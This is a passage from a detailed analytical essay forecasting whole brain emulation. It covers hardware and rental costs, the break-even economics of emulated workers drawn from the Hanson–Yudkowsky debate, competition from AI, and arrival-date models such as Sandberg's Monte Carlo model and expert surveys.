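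AI developers want more memory and faster connections too, so their spending should help advance the hardware that emulation needs. They have also put far more work than brain modellers into software that spreads one program over thousands of chips. Brain modellers have only recently begun to use GPUs on a large scale, so they may be able to speed up their simulations a lot without better hardware.

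### Neuromorphic chips and energy

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain's layout by putting memory next to many small processors, which work mainly when spikes arrive. This addresses both the memory and communication problems. IBM's 2014 TrueNorth chip had a million neurons and 256 million synapses. Intel's Hala Point, a 2024 system at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Holding 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,300 Hala Points.

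An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 8,500 of them would draw about 6 megawatts, before counting cooling and other equipment. This is roughly 300,000 times the 20 or so watts that a human brain uses. Hala Point draws at most about 2.6 kilowatts, so 1,300 such systems would draw about 3.4 megawatts. The reduction is modest because most of the hardware in both cases is needed just to store the synapses.

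Neuromorphic chips have other drawbacks for emulation. Most are better at simulating simple spiking neurons than Hodgkin–Huxley ones, and their advantage shrinks when many neurons fire at once. They also have a much smaller market than AI chips, so their prices may fall more slowly. For now, ordinary AI hardware is the safer basis for a forecast.

### Which figures to follow

If levels 4 and 5 are enough and neurons need only a few compartments, the most useful hardware figure is the price of fast memory, including its bandwidth. The price of arithmetic becomes more important if neurons need hundreds of compartments, or if the emulation has to track chemistry at level 6 or finer.

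For completed simulations, synapse-seconds per second is a better measure than the number of neurons. It should be reported with the firing rate, the time step and the bytes stored per synapse, because a developer can improve the score by simplifying the model. Reports should also include the share of the hardware's peak arithmetic rate that a run sustains. If that share rises well above 1 percent for point neurons, engineers are making progress on memory and communication.

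The next milestone to look for is a simulation that stores a separate, changeable value for every synapse and keeps a learning rule on for hours of simulated time. Engineers could try this with made-up wiring long before anyone has scanned a human brain. It would test the hardware under the load of an emulation, although it would not be an emulation itself.

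## When running an emulation would pay

The first working emulation will probably lose money. Someone may run one for an hour, at enormous expense, years before anyone can hire one out for less than a human employee costs. The length of that delay depends mostly on the price of running an emulation.

### The wage threshold

In "Emulations Go Foom", from his debate volume with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that an emulation has little direct value if it costs more to run than any human wage, but enormous value if it costs less than most wages. The comparison has to allow for speed, since an emulation that thinks twice as fast as a human can cost twice the hourly wage and still break even.

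An emulation that cost $1,000 an hour to run could replace only a handful of top lawyers and consultants, but at $20 an hour it could undercut most office workers in rich countries. The value rises steeply between those two prices because few people earn very high wages.

Hanson thought a project with a 1 percent chance of success might be worth a trillion dollars to society, which implies a gain of at least $100 trillion if it succeeded. Investors would collect only a small part of that, which is one reason he expected them to wait until attempts became cheaper.

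In Hanson's scenario, a successful project would begin by copying the brain as faithfully as it could afford, until people could talk to the emulation and it was clearly sane and cooperative. Engineers would then cut corners to reduce the cost, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Sales would start once the cost fell well below the wages of a profession whose members were available to scan. Even then, regulators might take months or years to approve the product, and employers would need time to reorganise around it. Hanson doubted that the first team to make an emulation would be the first to sell one.

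Hanson expected that cutting corners would at first reduce the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily. Yudkowsky objected that nobody could save that much without understanding how the emulation worked. Hanson answered that he was measuring from a first version that would probably copy far too much detail, so his savings don't apply to every cost estimate. Engineers who start with the chemistry of level 6 might save a great deal by moving to the simple spiking neurons of level 4, but an estimate that starts at level 4 already includes that saving.

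### Paying for prestige

In "Billion Dollar Bots", a reply in the same volume, the economist James Miller gave a reason to expect a working emulation well before a profitable one. He argued that whoever made the first emulation would win tremendous prestige and a place in the history books, and that many companies and rich individuals would accept a large loss for that.

Miller imagined a group with $300 million to spend on hardware, and thought it would do better to rent computers at off-peak times than to buy them. If the group needed only 1,000 hours of computing to prove its success, he reckoned it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for that long. He guessed that the first emulation would run at about a tenth of human speed, so 1,000 hours would give it 100 hours of thought.

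Hardware for such a demonstration is already affordable if a simple model is enough. Miller's budget comes to $300,000 an hour. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for an Nvidia H100, that would rent about 109,000 chips with 8,760 terabytes of fast memory, nearly 13 times what the simple human model needs for its synapses. But Miller left out the cost of the scan. People often budget $100 billion for a first human connectome, and a donor willing to lose $300 million might not be willing to lose that much.

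Miller also expected the first emulation to change behaviour long before emulations were common. Everyone would see computing costs falling and conclude that cheap emulations would arrive within their lifetimes. He suspected that governments would then spend trillions of dollars on emulation projects. If he was right, even an unprofitable first emulation would bring the first profitable one closer, mainly by attracting funding for whichever technology was still too expensive.

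### Keeping an early cost advantage

Carl Shulman, another contributor to the debate, argued that the first team to reach the wage threshold could pull further ahead. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than the engineer's wage, the team can improve its product with copies of its own staff, while its rivals still have to hire people. Its progress then depends on how much hardware it has. Shulman wrote this as

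ds/dt = h × e(s),

where s is the total research done so far, measured in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Research raises e, which speeds up research. If e grows in proportion to s, research doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes each interval a tenth as long. If e grows more slowly than s, because the easy savings run out, the feedback weakens.

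Hanson replied that a team good at making emulations is not necessarily better at finding cheaper ways to make them, and that anyone with money can invest in research. Yudkowsky objected that whoever has the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research. Hanson answered that this overlooked opportunity cost, because a team that uses an emulated engineer in-house gives up the rent a customer would have paid, so the engineer still costs the team the market price. If buying from oneself at cost were a great advantage, he argued, companies would merge into huge cooperatives to do it, but conglomerates often work better when they split up. Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow whatever it needed.

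Shulman thought the team would profit more by improving its emulations before selling the technology, because selling would end its sole control of the design and competition would then drive down its returns. Yudkowsky pointed out that many software companies keep their code private and sell services instead. On balance, this weakens Shulman's case, since a team that could sell emulated work over a network without revealing the design would lose revenue by waiting. Waiting would have the largest advantage if customers insisted on running emulations on their own machines.

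Either way, the argument has little effect on when emulations become profitable. It matters more for how long the first owner can charge high prices, and so for whether anyone recovers the cost of the scan.

### A break-even calculation

Running an emulation pays when

s × w > H + F / (N × T).

- s is the emulation's speed compared with a person's.
- w is the value of an hour of human work.
- H is the cost of the hardware for an hour.
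- F is the cost of the scan and the model.
- N is the number of copies.
- T is the number of hours each copy works.

The simple human model needs about 680 terabytes of fast memory, and that determines how many chips the model needs. The next table uses rental prices from autumn 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the H100 prices, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives the B300 price. The price for the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, comes from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. The last row shows the cheapest of 82 listings in the *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* on 3 December.

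| Chip | Memory (GB) | Rent per chip per hour | Chips for 680 TB | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, price paid | 80 | $2.74 | 8,500 | $23,300 |
| H100, median advertised price | 80 | $3.53 | 8,500 | $30,000 |
| B300, implied price | 288 | $10.85 | 2,360 | $25,600 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q, typical price | 96 | $1.38 | 7,080 | $9,700 |
| MI300X, cheapest listing | 192 | $0.50 | 3,540 | $1,800 |

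The low figures are unrealistic for an emulation. The cheapest listing is for a single chip, and nobody could rent 3,500 of them at that price. Workstation cards also lack the fast links that a model spread over thousands of chips needs. A fair estimate is therefore $23,000 to $30,000 an hour, or about $47 million to $60 million for a working year of 2,000 hours.

A 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the transition to advanced AI gives a higher estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which allows for learning and for neurons with several compartments. At $2 per chip per hour, that costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

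To match a worker whose time is worth $100 an hour, the cost of $23,300 has to fall 233-fold, which means halving about eight times. But chip rents don't fall steadily. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in late 2026, yet the price of a B200 rose 4.7 percent in the last full week of November, according to EconoTimes figures.

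Running the model faster would also reduce the cost of each hour of work. The chips that hold the model have far more arithmetic capacity than it uses, so running it faster need not require more chips. Communication limits the speed, because all the chips have to stay in step through thousands of short time steps for each second of brain activity. By the memo's estimate, an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. If the simple model could run that fast, an hour of work would cost about $4,700. At a tenth of human speed, as Miller imagined, it would cost $233,000.

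If an emulation needs eight hours of sleep for every eight hours of paid work, its owner has to rent the hardware for twice as long as the work takes. The owner could instead reset a copy to a saved, rested state each morning, but the copy would then forget everything it learned the day before. That might be acceptable for answering customers' questions but unworkable for managing a project.

Copying spreads the cost of the scan and model. Suppose they cost $100 billion together, which is optimistic because that is the usual budget for the connectome alone. If each copy works 2,000 hours a year for five years, the shares are:

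| Copies | Scan and model, per hour of work | H100s needed at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 million | 8,500 |
| 100 | $100,000 | 850,000 |
| 1,000 | $10,000 | 8.5 million |
| 10,000 | $1,000 | 85 million |
| 1 million | $10 | 8.5 billion |

With more than about 430 copies, the scan and model cost less per copy-hour than the hardware. But every copy needs its own machine. The memo uses a forecast of about 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026, enough to run about 4,700 copies of the simple model. The scan and model would then add $2,100 an hour to the cost of each copy, about 8 percent of the total. So at today's prices, hardware is a larger obstacle to profit than even a $100 billion scan, if the owner can get enough chips. If hardware became cheap enough to run a million copies, the scan and model would add only $10 an hour per copy.

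A million copies of one accountant would also lower what accountants can charge. In Hanson's longer-run scenario, owners keep making copies until wages fall almost to the cost of the hardware, leaving almost nothing to pay for the scan. The first owner has to recover F while copies are still scarce, so it matters how long an early lead lasts.

### Products that might sell earlier

Some uses of brain models don't require a digital worker. If customers pay for these uses, brain models could bring in revenue before any emulation costs less to run than a human worker's wages.

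**Drug testing.** A company could try a drug on an emulated brain before giving it to patients. This may require more biological detail than an emulated employee would. A level 4 model represents a synapse mainly by its strength, so it has no receptors for a drug to act on. Predicting side effects would require modeling chemistry at level 6 or finer. For now, investment in this market goes to measuring real brains. Chowdhry (2026), in *Beacon Biosignals*, reports a $97 million funding round for a company that records people's brain waves at home for diagnosis and clinical trials.

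**Disease models.** A model of the tissue where seizures start might help a surgeon plan an operation, even if it left out the rest of the brain. Companies are also raising money for models that don't reproduce the brain's wiring. Hemispheric raised $52 million for a 6-billion-parameter model that interprets brain activity from outside the skull (Dina, 2026, *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M*). Such a model can be useful even if no part of it corresponds to a particular neuron.

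**Chip design.** The Human Brain Project produced no emulation, but SpiNNcloud Systems, founded in Dresden in 2021, builds computers around a brain-inspired chip from the project. EBRAINS's *Brain-Tech in action* reports that the European Innovation Council selected the company for €10 million in grants and equity in June 2025. The Biological Computing Co. builds mathematical models of how living neurons in a dish respond, hoping to make AI more efficient. It raised $25 million, according to Fortune's *two neurosurgeons raised 25 million betting brain cells can someday outcompute silicon* (2026).

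**Animal emulations** are the only products on the list that would be whole brain emulations. Hardware is no obstacle for a fly, since Eon's *Upload the Human* says that its fly model ran on a laptop. It is harder to find someone who would pay for a virtual fly. Eon's promotional page, *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, lists staff, advisers and scanning results, but no customers and nothing for sale. Nexithon Technologies describes the brain map as the product and the mind as still a research programme.

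Scanning may be easier to sell than emulation. Eon says it has scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain at a hundredth of the usual cost, and that it now scans a cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years, but many laboratories want much smaller samples scanned.

Investment in emulation remains small. Untapped Ventures announced that it had joined Eon's $3.5 million seed round, led by Protocol Labs. By comparison, PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion for 31 companies that make brain-computer interfaces, which link a living brain to a machine. That is more than 1,200 times as much, although the index covers many years and includes money that investors have only promised. Neurotech Reports' *funding outlook for neurotech startups moves to extremes* finds that interface companies took 76 percent of the money in recent neurotechnology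 deals, with one $650 million round for Neuralink making up 32 percent of the total. Flourish's $500 million is also large, but the company aims to improve AI, not copy a brain.

These figures mostly measure investors' expectations, and only customers' spending would show that a product is useful. They do little to weaken the claim that an emulation becomes valuable suddenly, at a threshold, because none of the funded products is a partial emulation that customers would pay more for as it became more faithful. Disease models could become an exception, because their value could rise gradually with their accuracy. A model that predicted seven in ten drug failures would be worth more than one that predicted six, although an emulated accountant who was right seven times in ten would be much less useful to an employer.

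Related businesses could still bring emulation closer by paying for better recordings, cheaper scans and new chips. Forecasters should count these businesses' revenue as support for each of these technologies, not as early sales of emulations.

### Competition from AI

In the break-even formula, w is what an employer would otherwise pay for the work. That used to mean a person's wage, but if an AI system can do the same job for less, w is its price.

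In 2008 Hanson thought emulations slightly more likely than hand-coded AI to arrive first. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate's predictions, judges that this looks wrong, since AI has advanced quickly while emulations seem as distant as before. One commenter on the review credits Hanson for predicting that AI would take massive investment and that large projects would sell their output to the world. A reader of Hanson's 2016 reply to Cowen on Overcoming Bias accepted that emulation would be possible, but expected training a neural network to be a cheaper way to get useful expertise than scanning an expert's brain.

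To be worth running commercially, an emulation would have to be better or cheaper than the AI systems on sale when it arrives, and those will probably be much more capable than today's. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, though agents still make mistakes that a careful employee would not.

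The 2026 memo argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI for cognitive work. It compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word document. A leading AI model produces about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words), which cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million. An emulation that took three hours would cost about $70,000 at the H100 price above, roughly a million times as much. This comparison exaggerates the difference if the emulation writes a better document, but that document would have to be far more valuable to justify the extra cost.

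Comparing hardware avoids the question of how AI companies set prices. The memo assumes that one copy of a leading AI model runs on 8 to 16 H100s. The 8,500 chips that hold one simple emulation could therefore run about 530 to 1,060 copies.

Cheaper chips would not change that ratio, because emulations and AI models both run on them. A 233-fold fall in chip rents would make an emulation competitive with a $100-an-hour worker, but it would reduce the cost of AI by the same factor. Hanson's point about opportunity cost also counts against emulations here. Chip owners will rent to whoever earns the most from each chip, so an emulation would get the chips only if it earned as much as several hundred copies of an AI model.

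The memo also gives reasons to expect the gap to last. Evolution shaped the brain under tight biological constraints, and much of what the brain does has nothing to do with office work. A faithful copy inherits both the constraints and the unneeded functions, while AI developers can design around them. Anyone able to build emulations will probably also have had capable AI for years, partly because AI would help to develop emulation.

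Engineers might narrow the gap by training a smaller network to imitate an emulation, a method called distillation. The memo cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second could match the brain's useful work, far fewer than simulating its biology in detail would take. Its anonymous author guesses that a small network could learn to predict an emulation's next few seconds of behaviour with fairly little computation, but doubts that this would work for months of thought and memory. Deleting the weakest synapses might also reduce the computer memory needed by a factor of 2 to 10, though nobody has tested this on a detailed brain model. Even with a tenfold reduction, one emulation would still use as many chips as 50 to 100 copies of an AI model.

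The memo's "ever" is a strong claim because it depends on AI continuing to improve and on governments allowing people to use it. A long international halt to AI development could leave emulations competing only with humans. The memo puts the chance that such a halt holds and emulations offer some special safety benefit at about 1 percent, which is a rough guess. For ordinary cognitive work, though, the memo's conclusion is well supported, and it makes human wages the wrong threshold for a forecast.

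### Reasons to want one anyway

An emulation could avoid this competition if customers wanted a human mind in particular. Eon suggests why they might in the title of its promotional page, which presents brain emulation as a way for people to flourish in a world with superintelligence.

Some people hope emulations would be safer than AI because they would have human values from the start. Others would trust a copy of a respected person with decisions they wouldn't leave to a machine. The memo gives reasons to doubt both. Researchers can test and inspect an AI system more thoroughly than a person, and small errors in an emulation's chemistry might leave it, in effect, drunk or insane. Living people can also advise on human values for far less money. A market for trusted human judgment may well exist, but an emulation would have to be accurate enough for buyers to accept it as the person they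 trust.

Emulation could also be sold as a means of survival, which no AI system can replace. Someone who hopes to live on as an emulation doesn't need to earn a wage, but they do need to be able to afford it. Running the simple model continuously for a year would cost about $204 million at the H100 price. Saving the finished model would cost only around $7,300 at the hard-disk price used in the earlier storage estimates, about $11 a terabyte, so the customer could leave it switched off until hardware became cheap.

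The scan would then be the main expense, and at $10 billion a brain, almost nobody could afford one. A company that sells labour can spread the cost of one scan over a million emulated workers, but each person who wants to survive needs a separate scan. These customers can share only the cost of the cell models and the scanning equipment.

Customers can also postpone the scan by paying only to preserve their brains. Eon's co-founder Aurelia Song earlier founded Nectome, a brain-preservation company, and Eon says Song's method won both Brain Preservation Foundation prizes. A preservation company could make a profit even if no one ever builds an emulation, so its sales would be evidence of how much people hope for the technology, but very weak evidence of how close it is.

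## Combining the three into a forecast

The first emulation cannot arrive before the last of its three technologies. If simulation capacity is ready in 2035, scanning in 2045 and data processing in 2060, the date is 2060, and getting scanning ten years sooner would change nothing. As a formula,

T = max(T_scanning, T_processing, T_simulation).

### From three probabilities to one

Nobody knows when each technology will be ready, so forecasters have to combine probabilities. Suppose each has a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2050, and the three are independent. The chance that all three are ready is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. For a 50 percent chance of an emulation by 2050, each technology would need about a 79 percent chance of being ready by then. If three specialists each expect their technology around 2050, a forecast of an emulation around 2050 is therefore too optimistic.

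In practice the technologies are correlated. If an emulation turns out to need chemistry at level 6, then scanning, modelling and computing all get harder at once. Better scans give modellers better data, and a rush of funding or very capable AI would speed up everything. If the three dates follow bell curves, with the same correlation ρ between each pair, the chance that all three beat their medians is

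1/8 + (3 / 4π) × arcsin ρ.

The table applies this to three technologies that each have a median date of 2050 and a standard deviation of 15 years.

| Correlation | Chance that all three are ready by 2050 | Year with an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 2062 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2059 |
| 0.8 | 35% | 2056 |
| 1 | 50% | 2050 |

Forecasters can also go wrong by leaving out a component. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warned that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies an emulation needs, and that slow progress on the others could delay it. Eth, Foust and Whale (2013), in *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century*, counted four technologies because they listed the simulated body and environment separately. Adding a fourth independent technology with a 50 percent chance of success would halve the combined chance from 12.5 to 6.25 percent.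 Ten independent steps with a 90 percent chance each would all succeed only about 35 percent of the time. Steps that are easy to overlook include staining a whole human brain evenly and measuring how synapses change over weeks.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, used the latest-date rule to calculate a range of arrival dates. A Monte Carlo model draws a random value for each uncertain input, works out the result and repeats this many times. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios, each in six steps:

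1. Draw a level of detail from a bell curve centred near level 5 (electrophysiology), and look up how much computing it needs.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future price of computing by fitting an S-shaped curve to a random resample of historical data. Find the year when the budget buys enough.
4. Draw a year within the next 30 when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. Add a scanning time with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10.
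5. Add to the same starting year a time for turning scans into models, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates.

Scanning and modelling are correlated in this model because they start together. Sandberg's third category, "neuroscience", covers both stages of data processing.

Sandberg also tried an older set of computing data, from the economist William Nordhaus, and then a simple exponential curve that never levels off.

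| | Main version | Nordhaus data | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median arrival, if it arrives | 2064 | 2059 | 2115 |
| Middle half of arrivals | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 | 2101–2129 |
| Chance before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% | Negligible |
| Hardware never good enough | 20% | 51% | Never happens |
| Hardware last | 56% | 32% | Nearly always |
| Neuroscience last | 35% | 51% | Rarely |
| Scanning last | 8% | 17% | Rarely |

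The 2064 median covers only the 80 percent of scenarios in which an emulation arrives, a condition people often omit when they quote it. The model's overall chance of an emulation by 2064 is therefore 40 percent, and that chance reaches 50 percent only in the early 2070s. Sandberg warned against treating the other 20 percent of scenarios as a serious estimate of the chance that emulation is impossible. With the Nordhaus data, the median is five years earlier, but the overall chance never reaches 50 percent because hardware falls short in 51 percent of scenarios.

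Changing only the shape of the computing curve moved the median date by 51 years. The exponential curve gives the later date because it follows the long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000. Sandberg thought that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically", but a shift this large makes that hard to accept for the date.

### Which inputs still hold

The model is now mainly of historical interest. Sandberg described its inputs as "the author's own guesses", and events have overtaken several of them.

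A $1 billion cap on the computing budget is too low for a project with serious backing. AI companies already run clusters of 100,000 H100 chips, which would cost about $2.4 billion a year to rent at the October 2026 price. Under the 2008 roadmap's rule, a tenfold change in the load shifts the date by about five years, so raising the cap a hundredfold, to $100 billion, would bring the latest hardware dates forward by about ten years.

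At the price of the supercomputer El Capitan, $1 billion buys about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is more than the roadmap's figure for level 4 but about 3,400 times less than its figure for level 5. Whether computing is the last of the three technologies to arrive therefore depends mostly on how much biological detail an emulation needs. Sandberg's model also counts only processing speed and leaves out memory and communication, which are the tighter limits for simple neuron models today.

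The model includes no budget limit for scanning. Sandberg expected scanning to take roughly a decade, about as long as the Human Genome Project. A common budget for the first human connectome is $100 billion, and a lack of funding could delay scanning for much longer than a decade, so the 8 percent chance that scanning comes last is probably too low.

Twelve of the 30 possible starting years have passed. The American programme to map a mouse brain might count as a start, but nobody has begun an industrial effort to scan a human brain at synaptic resolution. If the start is still to come, the average starting year moves from 2029 to 2035.

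In the fastest 5 percent of Sandberg's computing price curves, a dollar buys at least 3 × 10⁵² operations a second by 2100. The paper cites a physical limit of 10⁴⁰ operations a second per kilogram for a computer that stores each bit in an atom. At that limit, the dollar would have to buy at least 3 trillion kilograms of computer. These curves have little effect on the median, but they inflate the estimates of how many emulations people could run.

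The model leaves out the cost of energy, which could also matter. In a separate calculation, Sandberg found that most scenarios needed far more power than a biological brain, and some needed more than the world's electricity production at the time.

The modelling input remains the weakest of the three. Sandberg assumed that the problem can be solved, but doubted that anyone could estimate how long solving it will take. Past projects are a guide only if they resemble this one, and researchers will learn which ones do too late to use them in the forecast.

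### Why the order of arrival matters

In 2009 IBM announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's brain, and the US defence research agency DARPA was paying for brain-like chips. Hanson called this bad news in the blog post *Bad Emulation Advance*, because faster progress in computing makes it less likely that computing will be the last of the three technologies to arrive. Hanson wanted computing to arrive last, thought scanning was the next best option, and was most worried about cell modelling arriving last.

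If computing is the last of the three technologies to arrive, scans and cell models will already work, so researchers can emulate small animals and then larger ones as computer prices fall. Sandberg expected this to give plenty of warning. Hanson added that the first human emulations would be expensive and would take over jobs gradually. He also argued that no single team would control access, because many competing firms sell computers.

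If scanning is the last technology to arrive, progress should still be fairly gradual, but the scanning industry is small enough that one surprise investment could change its pace. The first successful scan would also be unusually valuable because the hardware and models needed to run it would already exist. Hanson imagined billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. By the time a team had scanned a hundredth person, copies of the first few might hold most of the jobs. A commenter asked why anyone with such good models would need a scan, since they could run a "baby" brain and raise it. That might work for a generic emulation, but its makers would still need to know how a newborn's brain is wired and how it develops, and they would have to wait for it to grow up.

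If modelling is the last of the three technologies to arrive, a single insight could make existing scans run on existing computers. Sandberg pointed out that this could happen long after most people had decided the field was making no progress and stopped watching it. Hanson feared large, sudden inequality, both between teams and between the owners of emulations and the workers they displaced. There would probably be some warning, since researchers would try a new modelling method on worms and flies first. But if a human scan and enough computers already existed, a human emulation could soon follow a convincing fly emulation.

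Sandberg measured the shock by the overshoot, the number of emulations that $1 million can run on the day the first one becomes possible. Sandberg chose that sum because an emulation at about that price could compete with human workers. When hardware came last, the overshoot was between 0.001 and 1, because the project had spent between $1 million and $1 billion to run one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience came last, the overshoot could be far larger. The densest half of the scenarios stayed below 1,000, but the top quarter reached several billion and the top tenth 10¹⁶. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take these extremes, which arise when the brain is simple to emulate and computing has been improving for decades.

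Estimates based on current prices give a smaller overshoot. Renting chips for the simple human model costs about $204 million a year, so $1 million a year would pay for 0.005 of an emulation. If that cost halved every three years, the overshoot would reach 1 in about 2049 and 13 in 2060. If it halved every two years, the overshoot would be about 640 in 2060. Either outcome would be disruptive, but a society with 640 emulations per million dollars would be very different from one with billions.

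Hanson objected in 2009 to spending on computing, and the AI industry has since spent far more on it for its own reasons. This makes computing less likely to delay the first emulation. The nonprofit Carboncopies wrote in December 2025 that, because of advances in structural scanning, scanning was no longer the field's main challenge. That may be true for flies, but scanning a human brain is still so expensive that it could be what delays the first human emulation.

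### Newer forecasts

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) is the best survey of specialists. Between August and October 2024, 312 neuroscientists responded. One group had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that someone would have emulated a worm, a mouse and a human.

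In 2026, Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, published much earlier dates based on technical trends and conversations with experts.

| Species | Neuroscientists' median answers (10% / 50% / 90%) | Schons |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 / 2045 / 2055 | No date |
| Fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Not asked | 2029–2034 |
| Mouse | 2045 / 2065 / 2095 | 2030s, possibly ten years later |
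| Human | 2075 / 2125 / 2200 | Late 2040s, possibly 20 to 50 years later |

The difference arises partly because the questions differed. The survey defined an emulation as a copy whose behaviour nobody could distinguish from the original's. Schons gives dates for a generic human model, calls them optimistic, and makes them conditional on success with a small animal first. Schons also estimates $100 billion for the connectome alone, so the budget of tens of billions of dollars for the first human emulation assumes savings on that estimate.

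The survey has weaknesses too. Only 7 percent of the conference group and 12 percent of the memory researchers responded, and people interested in emulation were probably more likely to answer. The answer choices after 2095 were 2125, 2150, 2200 and "never", so the median of 2125 could stand for any date from about 2110 to the late 2130s. Still, only about a tenth of the respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below 10 percent.

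Their answers are also relevant to the dispute over recordings from living brains. The median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain, combined with general data about the species' cells, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. Adding recordings made from the same animal before death raised the median to 62 percent. Many neuroscientists therefore think that a good scan alone might not be enough.

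On the forecasting site Metaculus, 173 people had contributed to *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) by October 2025. Their median was November 2073, with a displayed range of 2042 to 2207. In *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, also on Metaculus, 41 forecasters gave a median cost of $5,306 per subjective hour for the first emulation as of June 2026, with a displayed range of $90 to $236,000. The median is about a quarter of what the simple model would cost now, but at that price the first emulation would still be far from competitive with most workers.

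*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. Between April and June 2025, 22 of the 46 people invited responded. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025, and 14 of the 22 expected it to be the first method to work. These answers don't help predict when emulation will arrive, because the researchers asked for no dates on it. They also told respondents to imagine a future in which technology had advanced as far as necessary and the preserved brains had survived. They acknowledge that people in the field are probably more optimistic than other scientists.

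Companies give the earliest dates. Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, reported in April 2026 that Eon Systems expected to simulate a mouse's entire connectome within two years. At its current rate, Eon would scan about 5 percent of a mouse brain in that time. Eon's website offers human uploads from "Year 2" for $7 million each, with four months of work per person. Scanning a human brain in four months would take 300,000 times Eon's current rate. The price comes to about $6 per cubic millimetre, and even after the hundredfold saving that Eon claims, costs would have to fall roughly another 700- to 1,000-fold to meet it. The site also reports 70 percent accuracy at predicting neural firing from anatomy, without explaining how Eon measured it. These are sales targets, and they deserve very little weight in a forecast until Eon scans a whole mouse brain.

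### How far AI could speed things up

Hanson expected emulations to arrive before other human-level AI because *Researcher Returns Diminish* argued that hand-coded AI would take centuries at past rates of progress. In Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), forecasters give emulation a 1 percent chance of being the first route to human-level digital intelligence. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that experts gave a median 15 percent chance to a different outcome, that a brain simulation will be the first digital system with subjective experience. If capable AI comes first, emulation forecasts have to account for how it could help develop emulation.

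AI should help most with reconstruction, where better software replaces human proofreaders. It can also fit models to data and choose the most informative experiments, but an experiment that follows a mouse through a month of learning will still take a month. In scanning, AI might improve the chemistry and run the microscopes, though technicians or robots would still have to process more than a million cubic millimetres of tissue. AI could improve chip designs, but manufacturers would still have to build the factories, and AI companies would compete for the chips.

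Schons doubts that gains in separate steps will multiply across the whole process, because dozens of steps depend on earlier ones and many involve handling living or preserved tissue. Suppose a programme needs 12 years of analysis followed by 8 years of laboratory work. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the programme takes 9.2 years instead of 20, and even instant analysis would only reduce it to 8.

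The latest-date rule limits the gain further. If scanning were ready in 2045 and modelling in 2050, an AI breakthrough that solved modelling in 2035 would bring the first emulation forward by only five years, to 2045. Scanning would then be the last technology to arrive, and Hanson's concern about copying a few people many times would become more relevant.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates how long the work would take if AI became good enough to remove every intellectual obstacle. Lab-grown neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they learn. Researchers would then have to test the process on mice. Even chemically preparing a human brain takes several weeks. The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, which assumes some $10 billion of equipment and no failures. Its more realistic estimate is over a year.

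*Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025), a mailing-list post, cites an even faster forecast, in which brain uploading becomes an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October. The forecast is apparently from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about the impact of superhuman AI. To meet the October date, the AI would have to match the memo's most optimistic schedule, and someone would need to have the microscopes and money ready.

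These estimates show that a forecast for emulation now depends heavily on a forecast for AI. The survey of neuroscientists closed in October 2024, before much of AI's recent progress, and did not cover their assumptions about AI progress. Someone who expects AI to do most scientific work by 2040 should treat 2125 as too late, but still allow years for building equipment, running animal tests and scanning the first brain.

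### A tracking sheet

The sheet below gives values as of December 2026. A forecaster should use it to revise the date for each technology separately, then again take the latest of the three dates as the forecast. News about a technology that is already ahead of the others should barely change the forecast.

| Indicator | Current value | Threshold | What would change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
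| Imaging cost per mm³ of mammal brain | $400,000–$600,000 (2023 estimate) | $8,300, for a $10 billion human scan | Earlier: a fast light-sheet scan clear enough for tracing every neuron |
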